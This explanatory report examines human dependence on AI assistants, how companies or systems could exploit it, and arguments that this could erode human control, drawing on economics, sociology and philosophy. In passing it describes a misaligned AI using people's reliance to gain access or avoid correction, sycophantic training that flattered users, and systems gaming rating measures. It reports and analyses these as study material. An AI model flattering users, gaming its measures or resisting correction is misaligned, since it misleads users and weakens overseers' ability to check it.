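# Human Dependence on Advanced AI and Its Exploitation: Arguments and Evidence

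## What dependence, control and exploitation mean

A person or institution depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when they would find it hard to do without an AI system, either because they lack the skills, habits or alternatives to manage alone or because they have grown attached to it. Most of these systems are assistants and companions built on large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to ordinary language. Some argue that this dependence gives the systems, or the companies that own them, power over people, and that this power could grow into a lasting loss of human control over society. Others see the dependence as an ordinary division of labour, like people's existing reliance on accountants and power stations.

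Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI assistant to prepare her quarterly sales-tax return. She checks every figure in the first few returns against the tax office's guidance, finds no errors, and stops checking. A year later the assistant applies the wrong rate to a new line of goods, and she files the return without checking it. Then the company that sells the assistant doubles its price. She thinks about doing the next return herself, but she no longer remembers how the categories work, so she pays the higher price.

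Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, which is often reasonable. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy or fitness for the task warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior, usually unintended, and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. A person in a hurry, for example, may act on advice she doesn't much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, uses a narrower definition, in which overreliance is accepting incorrect advice and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and checking an answer takes an hour, accepting every answer unchecked may be reasonable, but the narrower definition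 counts accepting the one wrong answer as overreliance. It also finds no overreliance in someone who approves everything unread, as long as the system happens to be right.

People can become dependent on a machine that makes no errors. The shopkeeper would be just as stuck if every figure had been correct, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance and what they call overdependence can each arise without the other. One way to become dependent is deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Researchers look for deskilling by measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task once the help is gone. Much deskilling is harmless. People who get slower at mental arithmetic have a reliable calculator, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models differ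 because they are not yet reliable across the things people use them for, and because the skills at stake (reasoning, writing, judgement) are the ones a person needs to notice that something is wrong.

Autonomy means forming beliefs and making choices by one's own reasoning and values. Delegating a tax return barely reduces it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. That test seems about right, though it is harder to apply if long reliance has altered the person's judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines lost autonomy to include both people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce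 human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a narrower concept, situational disempowerment, in which a person in a particular situation holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their values.

Exploitation means taking advantage of someone's dependence or weakness for an end that is not theirs. Philosophers usually add that the advantage must be unfair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that the victim may still gain from the deal. John Locke gave the example of a captain in distress who is charged 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The captain is presumably better off with the anchor, but Locke thought the sale unjust because the seller set the price by this one buyer's desperation. He had no objection to a high price that everyone in a market pays. By that test, the shopkeeper has no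 complaint if the price doubled for all customers, but she does if it doubled for her because the company's software detected that she could no longer leave. Exploitation can happen openly, whereas manipulation is covert influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence and argument.

### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the standard account of why dependence matters between two parties. He objected to talk of "powerful people" in general, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. Power belongs to a relation, and in any relation between A and B:

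power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls the more easily and cheaply B can switch to another source. Emerson left the exact formula to empirical work. He defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so power exists before anyone uses it. The assistant's maker had power over the shopkeeper for months before it raised the price.

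His illustration is two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns. Then a third child moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, B needs A as much as ever, and Emerson predicted that A will slowly come to dominate, without any of the children necessarily understanding why. He derived four ways in which the relation can move back towards balance:

1. B comes to want less of what A provides. The child loses interest in games with others; the shopkeeper drops the goods with complicated tax rates.
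2. B finds other sources. The child makes new friends; the shopkeeper hires a bookkeeper, tries a rival assistant or relearns the categories.
3. A comes to want more of what B provides. Emerson had in mind praise and status, which cost B little and which A may value a great deal.
4. A loses its alternatives, typically because the weaker parties combine and deal with A as one. His example was organised labour; shopkeepers could bargain through a trade association.

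Deskilling weakens the second of these, because a person's own competence is an alternative to the assistant, often the cheapest one, and it disappears through disuse. The third looks nearly hopeless for a single customer of a company that has a very large number of customers.

Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less, without correcting the imbalance of power. In his example, a girl who badly wants to go out with a boy revises her moral views until his demands stop troubling her. She avoids the pain of one demand but remains vulnerable to others. If users adjust to AI systems in the same way, their contentment is poor evidence that no imbalance exists.

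Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, apply the theory to chatbots. They treat emotional dependency as a continuum that is not bad in itself. It becomes excessive when users find it hard to stop despite harm. Under the theory, this is more likely the fewer other sources of companionship users have, though nobody yet knows how few is too few. They propose designing chatbots that help lonely users make friends and find local groups, which is Emerson's second operation. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, they also said that a long history of exchange makes people more likely to stay even after alternatives appear.

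Much of their evidence comes from users of Replika, a companion chatbot. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum on Reddit. Some users valued its support most when they had no human to turn to, and some felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, expressed sadness at confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". These accounts fit the theory, but they would also fit if lonely people sought out chatbots and the chatbots changed nothing, and forum posts can't show which explanation is right.

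Emerson's theory is also hard to apply to chatbots because its actors are people or groups who want things from each other. A user who believes that the chatbot needs her may think the relationship is more balanced than it is, when the party with something to gain is the company behind it. Dorri and Zwick (2025) treat the company as the other actor in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*. They argue that a firm whose system keeps a full record of a relationship gains power over a customer who forgets most of it, even if the firm never misuses the record. In Emerson's terms, a rival is a worse alternative than its advertised price suggests if the customer cannot take years of shared history there.

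### Why a user may be unable to check

The shopkeeper always had the right to change a figure or cancel her subscription. What she lost was effective control, the practical ability to correct, replace or stop a system. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled the same gap inside firms. A boss has the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and learning costs her more effort the higher E is. The subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth B. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

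E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (cost of learning)

and the subordinate in effect decides in a share (1 − E)·e of cases. With a subordinate who is always informed, a boss who is informed eight times in ten leaves him two decisions in ten. If she is informed only once in ten, he makes nine, and her formal rights haven't changed. She isn't being lazy, either. An uninformed boss who overruled him would risk picking something worse.

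Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. Both apply to AI systems that produce more work than people can read, and faster than they can review it. Expertise matters too, since people often ask an AI because they don't know the answer. Deskilling then makes it harder to learn the answer, which lowers E further. How much the user loses depends on α. If the assistant's proposals serve her well, she loses little by approving them without checking. Aghion and Tirole held α fixed, but a company can change it by retraining its model after users have stopped checking.

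Opacity is harder to put into the model. A user sees an answer without seeing what produced it, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts. On a career choice or a moral question, there may be no agreed standard to check the answer against. But people also fail to check answers when they could. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up, which the lawyers could have discovered by looking them up. Such incidents are good evidence of overreliance but provide little evidence about whether users have lost the ability to evaluate answers.

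### Who might do the exploiting

The exploiter could be the AI system itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals different from what people intended, even when those people meant well. Such a system might use a person's reliance on it to gain access or avoid correction. A system can have goals in this sense without feelings or consciousness, as long as its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome.

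A more familiar concern is that the company that trains and sells the system could exploit people's dependence on it. The company sets the price, decides what the model remembers and chooses what behaviour training rewards. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined people delegating most decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, losing the habit of critical thought and giving the owners influence over them. This scenario doesn't require any model to misbehave.

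Third parties can also use the system on someone else. They include advertisers, fraudsters, governments, and businesses that build products on another company's model. Anthropic calls such businesses operators and tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. It also says that operators cannot override some user entitlements, though this rule does not prove how the model behaves. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that conversational agents will often hold personal data about the people they talk to and will be trained in sales tactics and human psychology.

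These are hard for users to tell apart. When a companion app urges someone to stay a little longer, the cause might be a tendency the model picked up in training, a company target for time spent, or an operator's hidden instruction, but the user sees the same message in each case. There may also be no exploiter. Grey and Segerie use the term "systemic" only for harms that emerge from many actors' use of AI and no single actor intended.

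The way companies train assistants makes it even harder to separate the system from the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT trains its models. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, so training on approval can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.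 OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The small group of users who tried it before release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The company began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone set out to exploit users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that pushing too hard for human approval can make models sycophantic or deceptive.

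### The four claims

The argument that dependence on AI is dangerous runs through four claims:

1. Using AI systems creates dependence on them.
2. Dependence removes people's ability to evaluate the systems or to leave them.
3. Someone or something exploits this.
4. The individual losses add up to a society-wide loss of control.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. The shopkeeper might depend on her assistant but have three good alternatives, or she might be unable to leave a company that treats her well. The fourth claim may be true even if the third is false. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement, whether or not anyone intends this.

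People often quote evidence for one claim as if it supported the whole chain. An experiment that takes an assistant away and measures unassisted performance provides evidence about the first claim, for the period the experiment lasted. If researchers instruct a model to manipulate volunteers and it succeeds, they have shown that exploitation is possible, but not how often companies or models do it unprompted. Conversation records can show people telling a chatbot that it knows better than they do, but rarely what those people would have decided alone. Surveys collect feelings and opinions, and cost reduction is a reason to treat reports of satisfaction with caution. Cases in which a service changed or disappeared come closest to testing whether people can leave. No one can run a trial on a whole society's loss of control, so the case for the fourth claim has to rest on theory, mathematical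 models and comparisons with earlier technologies.

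## Arguments that dependence could end in a loss of human control

People feared losing control of machines they depend on before computers existed. In the nineteenth century, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to rule mankind. Engineers, philosophers and economists have since reached similar conclusions from different premises, so one of their arguments can fail even if the others hold. None of the arguments shows how likely the outcome is, and there is little evidence on that beyond the surveys of expert opinion covered in a later section.

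### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that people dismissed Butler for a bad reason. They assumed that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that the makers can therefore always step in. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered a checkers program as a counterexample. It adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the person who had programmed it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

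1. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
2. Correcting a machine in time takes knowledge of what it is doing as well as the power to stop it.
3. So people can hold the power to stop a machine and still not use it until the damage is done.

He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is an odd example of the problem of speed, since six months is ample time to stop production. The owner lacked information, and the argument about information seems to hold up better than the argument about speed.

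Many machines act faster than their users can and still remain under control. A circuit breaker trips before anyone could intervene, but an engineer decided in advance what it should do. Wiener's argument shows that correction can come too late. The alternative is to set limits in advance, which works only if the designers foresaw the problem. Wiener therefore warned that the purpose people put into a machine had better be the one they really want. In 1960, people could also choose not to start the machine, but dependence removes that option.

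Wiener's remark about slavery bears more directly on dependence. Slaveholders want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought the two were not fully compatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have run the lives of their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison is imperfect because a slave has wishes of his own and a machine may have none, but the master's difficulty doesn't depend on the slave's wishes. Like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the master approves what a better-informed subordinate proposes.

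Two decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how automation affects the overseer's own abilities. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. People keep a skill by using it, so automation tends to weaken the skills operators need to take over. Taking over also demands more skill than a normal day's work, because something has already gone wrong.

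In Bainbridge's account, a practised operator changes a process's output with a few small adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An operator out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own correction. Monitoring is also hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand,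 and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Bainbridge did not think any of this was inevitable. Operators can run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. Designers can make the computer decide in ways, and at a speed, that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. These measures cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. Her evidence therefore supports the claim that people lose the ability to supervise unless someone pays to preserve it. If the machine eventually handles emergencies better than a practised operator would, losing that ability may not make the plant less safe, but nobody would be able to judge whether the machine ought to be doing something else.

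### Enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell extends the worry from operators to everyone. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. He argues that they had to learn because things would otherwise fall apart. In his view, rewards for learning, such as grades and Nobel Prizes, exist mostly because competence was useful. If machines did all the useful work, that reason would disappear, and the habit of learning might decay very quickly. A generation that grew up this way might not know enough to work out what it wanted the machines to do.

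Russell takes his picture of the result from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people spend their days listening to one another's lectures. He counts such a future as a disaster alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the climate.

The doubtful step in this argument is the inference that people will stop learning once nobody needs to. Chess players still study for years, although computers have long been able to beat all of them. But they live in a society that values mental skill in general, perhaps because most people still need some. Nobody has observed a society in which no one needs mental skill, so examples like chess can't show whether people in one would keep learning.

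In reply to the charge that helpful machines would destroy autonomy, Russell argues that people do not want to be feeble in the long run. A machine designed to satisfy their preferences would therefore sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. This is a sensible design goal, but a company whose assistant refuses some tasks may lose customers to a company whose assistant does them, even if those customers would on reflection have preferred to keep their skills. A machine that decides which skills an adult must practise also takes over a decision she might expect to make herself.

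Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, removes the possibility that the machines are badly designed. The AI in his argument is much more capable than people and acts in their best interests, and he thinks they would lose their autonomy anyway. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing them.
2. AI will become more capable than people at a wide range of tasks.
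3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself only produces worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and to resist human ones.

Humanity would then live under something like a conservatorship, in which a court takes decisions away from a person it considers incapable and gives them to a guardian. Krook's example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021 while she kept performing. His more everyday example is the driverless car. According to insurance data he cites, Waymo's cars produced 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, but a car that gave safety enough priority might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

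The claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy seems too strong, at least if it includes partial losses. People who enlist in an army or follow a strict medical regimen give up much of their autonomy for a reward, and most don't think the exchange was terrible. Krook could use a weaker premise, that permanently losing nearly all autonomy would be very bad even in comfort. It is also unclear that deciding for oneself would only produce worse results, since that depends on who judges them. For someone who wants to choose her own husband, a better match picked by a machine is not obviously a better outcome.

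The conservatorship comparison is also incomplete. A court imposed the arrangement on Spears, and she fought it, whereas people who delegate voluntarily can change their minds. Krook's comparison holds only if they have lost the skills to take decisions back, or if institutions won't let them. His evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling is mostly self-reports from workers and students. The argument therefore describes how people could lose control, but doesn't show that they would be unable to regain it.

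### Rewarding what looks good

Bainbridge's operator at least knew what a good day at the plant looked like. Much of what people want from AI is harder to recognise. Paul Christiano, who studies how to prevent misalignment in AI systems, argued in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could end in "a slow-rolling catastrophe", in words that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues quote in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). With dependence added, the argument runs:

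1. Developers improve AI systems by rewarding results that score well on some measure, such as users' ratings.
2. A result can score well without being good.
3. As systems become more capable, they get better at scoring well by either route.
4. People who rely on the systems gradually lose the independent knowledge that would reveal the difference.
5. So the scores can keep rising while people get less and less of what they wanted.

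Write the score as q + s, where q is how good the work is and s is how much better it looks than it is. Training pushes up the total by whatever means is cheapest. A user who can check the work makes s expensive, because she catches most of the pretence. As her ability to check fades, s becomes cheap compared with q, and the same training method produces more of it. Nobody has to change the system's goals for this to happen. (The mathematical models in the next section deal with a related loop, in which advice changes how much people rely on it.)

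Russell gives the example of software that recommends videos. Its operators reward it for viewing time, which it can increase by finding videos that people like, or by changing people until their tastes are easier to predict. He thinks such software has pushed users towards more extreme politics. In the interview he proposes this mechanism without citing an experiment, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its summary of his views that the size of the damage is uncertain.

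Christiano also suggested that training might produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as happens in competitive economies and ecosystems. These patterns could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Bainbridge had earlier noticed a related problem in ordinary machinery, which can arise without any influence-seeking behaviour. An automatic controller that compensates for a fault also hides it, so the fault may be beyond correction by the time the readings change.

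People may well notice sooner than the argument implies. Bridges fall and firms go bankrupt even when their ratings are good. Checking work can also be far easier than doing it. For example, a simple program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof that none of its readers could have found. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and began to withdraw it within days, although that failure was blatant. The argument is strongest where results arrive late and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, as in schooling, therapy or advice on public policy.

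People could also ask a second AI system to check the first, which helps as long as the two don't share the same errors and someone can judge whether the second is reliable. Bainbridge raised the same problem with automatic alarms, asking who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working.

### When stopping costs too much

Even if people do notice, they may not act, because by then too much depends on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to the machines, yet find it very hard to switch the system off because there is no workable alternative. If hospitals, payments or deliveries run through the system, stopping it causes certain harm now to prevent possible harm later.

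A little arithmetic shows how dependence changes the decision. Say that the directors of a hospital group suspect a dangerous fault in the AI system that handles their drug orders. Let p be the probability that leaving it on leads to disaster, H the harm the disaster would do, and S the harm done by switching off. If switching off would prevent the disaster, the directors should do it when

p × H > S, or in other words when p > S/H.

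While the staff still remember the old procedures, S might be a hundredth of H, so the directors should stop if they think the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If ten years later nobody knows the procedures and S has grown to half of H, they should stop only if they think disaster is more likely than not. These numbers are invented, but the risk the directors have to tolerate clearly grows as the staff forget the procedures.

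The calculation also assumes that the directors care equally about harm to everyone, but whoever decides often profits from carrying on. 80,000 Hours gives the example of recommendation software, which a company may leave running because it earns money, even if it is bad for society.

Bainbridge made an early form of this argument in 1983. She wrote that a plant should shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead. She thought that very fast failures, such as those in some nuclear reactors, required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

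Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the outcome is inevitable either. Backup systems, rehearsed procedures for switching over, and staff who keep their expertise all reduce S. The backup has to be independent of whatever failed, so a second service built on the same model may help very little.

The Sienickis don't press the objection that societies live comfortably with things they could never switch off. No government could shut down its electricity grid for long, but people don't consider the grid out of control, because engineers can isolate a faulty line or close one power station. When shutting a system down would be very disruptive, control is lost only if smaller corrections fail too. That could happen if many services shared one model and therefore the same fault, or if nobody could tell which part of a complex system was causing the harm. How close any real organisation is to that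 position is an empirical question, and the Sienickis offer a framework for studying it but no measurements.

### Gradual disempowerment

All of these arguments concern machines and the people who oversee or use them. Kulveit and colleagues start instead from a question about society: why do markets, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do? Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to function, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. The authors think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their argument is roughly this:

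1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human work and thought.
2. AI will replace much of that work and thought, since those who adopt it will outcompete those who don't.
3. As these systems need people less, people will have less influence over them, both deliberate and built-in.
4. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
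5. So people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if each AI system does what its operators ask and nobody intends the result.

People influence what the economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 percent of American output, and the share of output that pays for labour at around 60 percent. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, so they have less to spend and less influence over what firms produce. Strikes also lose their force. Firms would be under strong pressure to replace workers, because they can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train and comes with minimum wages and social security contributions. The mere expectation of replacement might speed up the change, because students have less reason to learn a job they believe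 machines will soon do, and employers have less reason to teach them.

The paper describes two degrees of loss. People might grow richer in absolute terms while having less and less say in what the economy does, or AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. In a simple model the paper uses as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a period of rising wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

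Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread. Harmful ones sometimes spread widely, but a custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear along with them, which has limited how harmful a successful custom can be. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulates, because ideas could then spread without a healthy human population to carry them. Culture would also change faster, leaving people less time to develop the kind of wariness they slowly learned towards spam email.

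The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm. It shows a cultural pattern passing through machines, but it is weak evidence that people are losing control of culture, because they found Sydney entertaining and posted the conversations themselves.

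The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states' need for taxes, soldiers and officials helped to make governments more responsive. The paper adds that rulers who wanted educated workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. As evidence that governments respond less when they need their citizens less, it cites "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less answerable. It would also employ fewer police officers and soldiers who could refuse an order, and AI surveillance might let it break up protests before they grew. Elections could continue as before, while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

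These three systems can correct one another, since states regulate companies and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and popular attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one system can add to the strain in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, the citizens are no longer poor, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. By Emerson's equation, both changes increase the government's power over them.

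This is also their answer to people who expect another field to solve the problem. An economist may count on the state to redistribute income, a political scientist may count on civic culture to keep the state honest, and someone who studies culture may hope for regulation. Each expectation is reasonable on its own. But if the economy, the state and culture all serve people because they need people, and AI reduces that need in all three at once, none of them can safely be relied on to solve the problem.

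There are counterexamples to the premise that being needed protects people. Being needed has often served people badly. Slaveholders, for example, held slaves by force because they needed them. Need gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work. Conversely, many states spend generously on pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners vote and younger people hope to reach retirement themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This may be because good institutions can outlive the need that helped to create them, or just because Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the state still needs them. The comparison with rentier states is probably the best evidence in the paper, but it is suggestive at most.

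Critics also dispute the premise that AI will replace most human work, especially those who see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly and leave people in charge. This report presents their argument later.

### Income, ownership and good advice

Even if AI replaces most work, people might keep their influence by owning AI or sharing in the income from it. If every household held shares in AI companies, or the state taxed those companies and distributed the proceeds, people without jobs would still have money to spend, and firms would still have to please them. AI advisers could also manage their investments as skilfully as anyone else's.

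Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that owning capital has not been enough to keep power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the rules change, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules may fall behind one that doesn't.

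These replies show that ownership could fail, but not that it would. The aristocrats lost power to other human beings, and many of them stayed rich for a long time. Broad ownership, adjusted as the economy changed, would presumably do better than a fixed holding of land. But it would have to be in place before most people lost their bargaining power, because afterwards they would depend on others choosing to give them a share.

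A second objection is that although most people could lose influence, some would keep it. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners have the power, and it is hard to see how AI could take it from them. Shareholders today seldom understand in detail what their companies do, but they still collect the profits. On this view, the likelier outcome is rule by a few company heads or politicians.

The paper responds that AI labour may be too fast, large and complicated for anyone to oversee, including its owners, and that an owner who insists on understanding every decision will lose business to one who doesn't. Defenders of the thesis can also point to people who hold power in name only. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in the amount. But earlier kings lost much of that power through civil war and deposition, so the British crown is a poor precedent for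 a transfer that nobody notices. The objection seems strong, because as long as the systems follow instructions, some people will be able to give them, and concentrated power looks more probable than the disempowerment of all humanity. For everyone outside the small group, the difference may be small. It matters more for policy, because breaking up a concentration of power is a different task from persuading rival companies and governments to slow down together.

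The third objection is that if AI systems are honest and capable, people can ask them where current trends are leading. Systems that foresaw a disaster would warn people and could suggest ways to cooperate to avoid it. So gradual disempowerment could happen only if the systems were dishonest or people ignored them.

People might ignore warnings from AI advisers. Competing companies may know exactly where their race is heading and still have no safe way to be the first to stop. A system that a company or ministry has built to serve its own aims may also give that institution excellent advice but be less helpful to the citizens it deals with. And if people do whatever their advisers recommend, it is unclear whether they are still in control. Still, honest advice could help rivals reach agreements that they would not have found alone, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates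 to represent people's interests, as well as better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They reject the idea that making each system follow its designer's intentions would be sufficient. That seems right, since designers' intentions can conflict with one another and with everyone else's interests.

### Freedom under unused power

Each of these arguments predicts that something bad will happen later. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests that a loss may already have occurred. On the more familiar view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Pettit holds that she is unfree if someone could interfere at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because he lives as he likes only by the master's permission. Philosophers call the absence of such a master non-domination. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

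1. A person is less free if someone has unchecked power to interfere in her choices.
2. A person who cannot do without an AI system is exposed to whoever controls it, because they can change its price, its memory or the advice it gives.
3. So unless something checks that power, she is less free already, whether or not anyone ever uses it against her.

Krook draws on the same tradition when he describes a free person as "not subject to the arbitrary power of another", a phrase from a volume that Pettit co-edited. His perfectly benevolent AI is the kind master on a very large scale. He also recalls that defenders of American slavery described enslaved people as happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's reply gives a reason to distrust reports of contentment. On Pettit's account, even real contentment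 would not make the slave free.

This argument needs less evidence than the others. It requires that people depend on AI systems and can't easily leave them, but not that anyone exploits this or that individual losses add up to anything larger. However, the same reasoning may imply that people are unfree because they depend on water companies and surgeons, who could do them terrible harm, and few people would describe themselves that way. A defender of Pettit would say that courts, regulators and professional bodies check those powers, so nobody can use them at will. Similar checks could apply to AI companies, and depending on them would then be no worse than depending on a surgeon. But the checks would have to work in practice, and a right to complain about bad advice doesn't help people much if they can no longer recognise it.

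The account also fits some possible exploiters better than others. A company or a government can clearly dominate people. Whether an AI system can do so depends on whether it counts as an agent with a will of its own, which is disputed. In the purest version of gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence through competition that nobody controls. They would lose the ability to govern themselves collectively, which is serious, but nobody in particular would be dominating them.

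Where one party dominates another, the account supports limiting the dominant party's power more than preserving every skill. The shopkeeper could safely forget how sales tax works if she could easily move her records to a rival service and if someone independent and competent was examining what the assistant told its customers.

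## Mathematical models of reliance that grows with use

The shopkeeper's software company raised its price once she could no longer manage without its assistant. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1980s, and newer work applies similar mathematics to an AI system that builds up a person's reliance through what it says. Models can show which conditions would have to hold for these things to happen, but not that they do happen. Some of those conditions are harder to meet than the verbal arguments suggest.

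### Bargains first, high prices later

In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), the economist Paul Klemperer analysed markets in which customers must spend money or effort to change supplier. Two products may be interchangeable to a new customer, but once she has bought one, switching to the other can mean learning a new program, closing an account or giving up a loyalty discount.

Suppose two companies sell equally good bookkeeping assistants, and each spends $100 a year to serve a customer. After a year with either company, moving to the other would cost the shopkeeper $40 worth of her time. Neither company can commit itself in advance to a second-year price. It is easiest to work backwards:

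- In year two, the rival will not go below its own cost of $100, and moving costs her another $40. Her current supplier can therefore charge just under $140 and keep her.
- In year one, winning her is worth about $40 in later profit, so each company is willing to lose that much on her now. Competition pushes the first price down to about $60.

The shopkeeper pays $200 over the two years, the same as she would have paid if moving were free. In a later survey, *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and notes that in the simplest models the bargain exactly makes up for the high price that follows. This holds even if the shopkeeper doesn't foresee the increase, as long as the companies do and compete for her.

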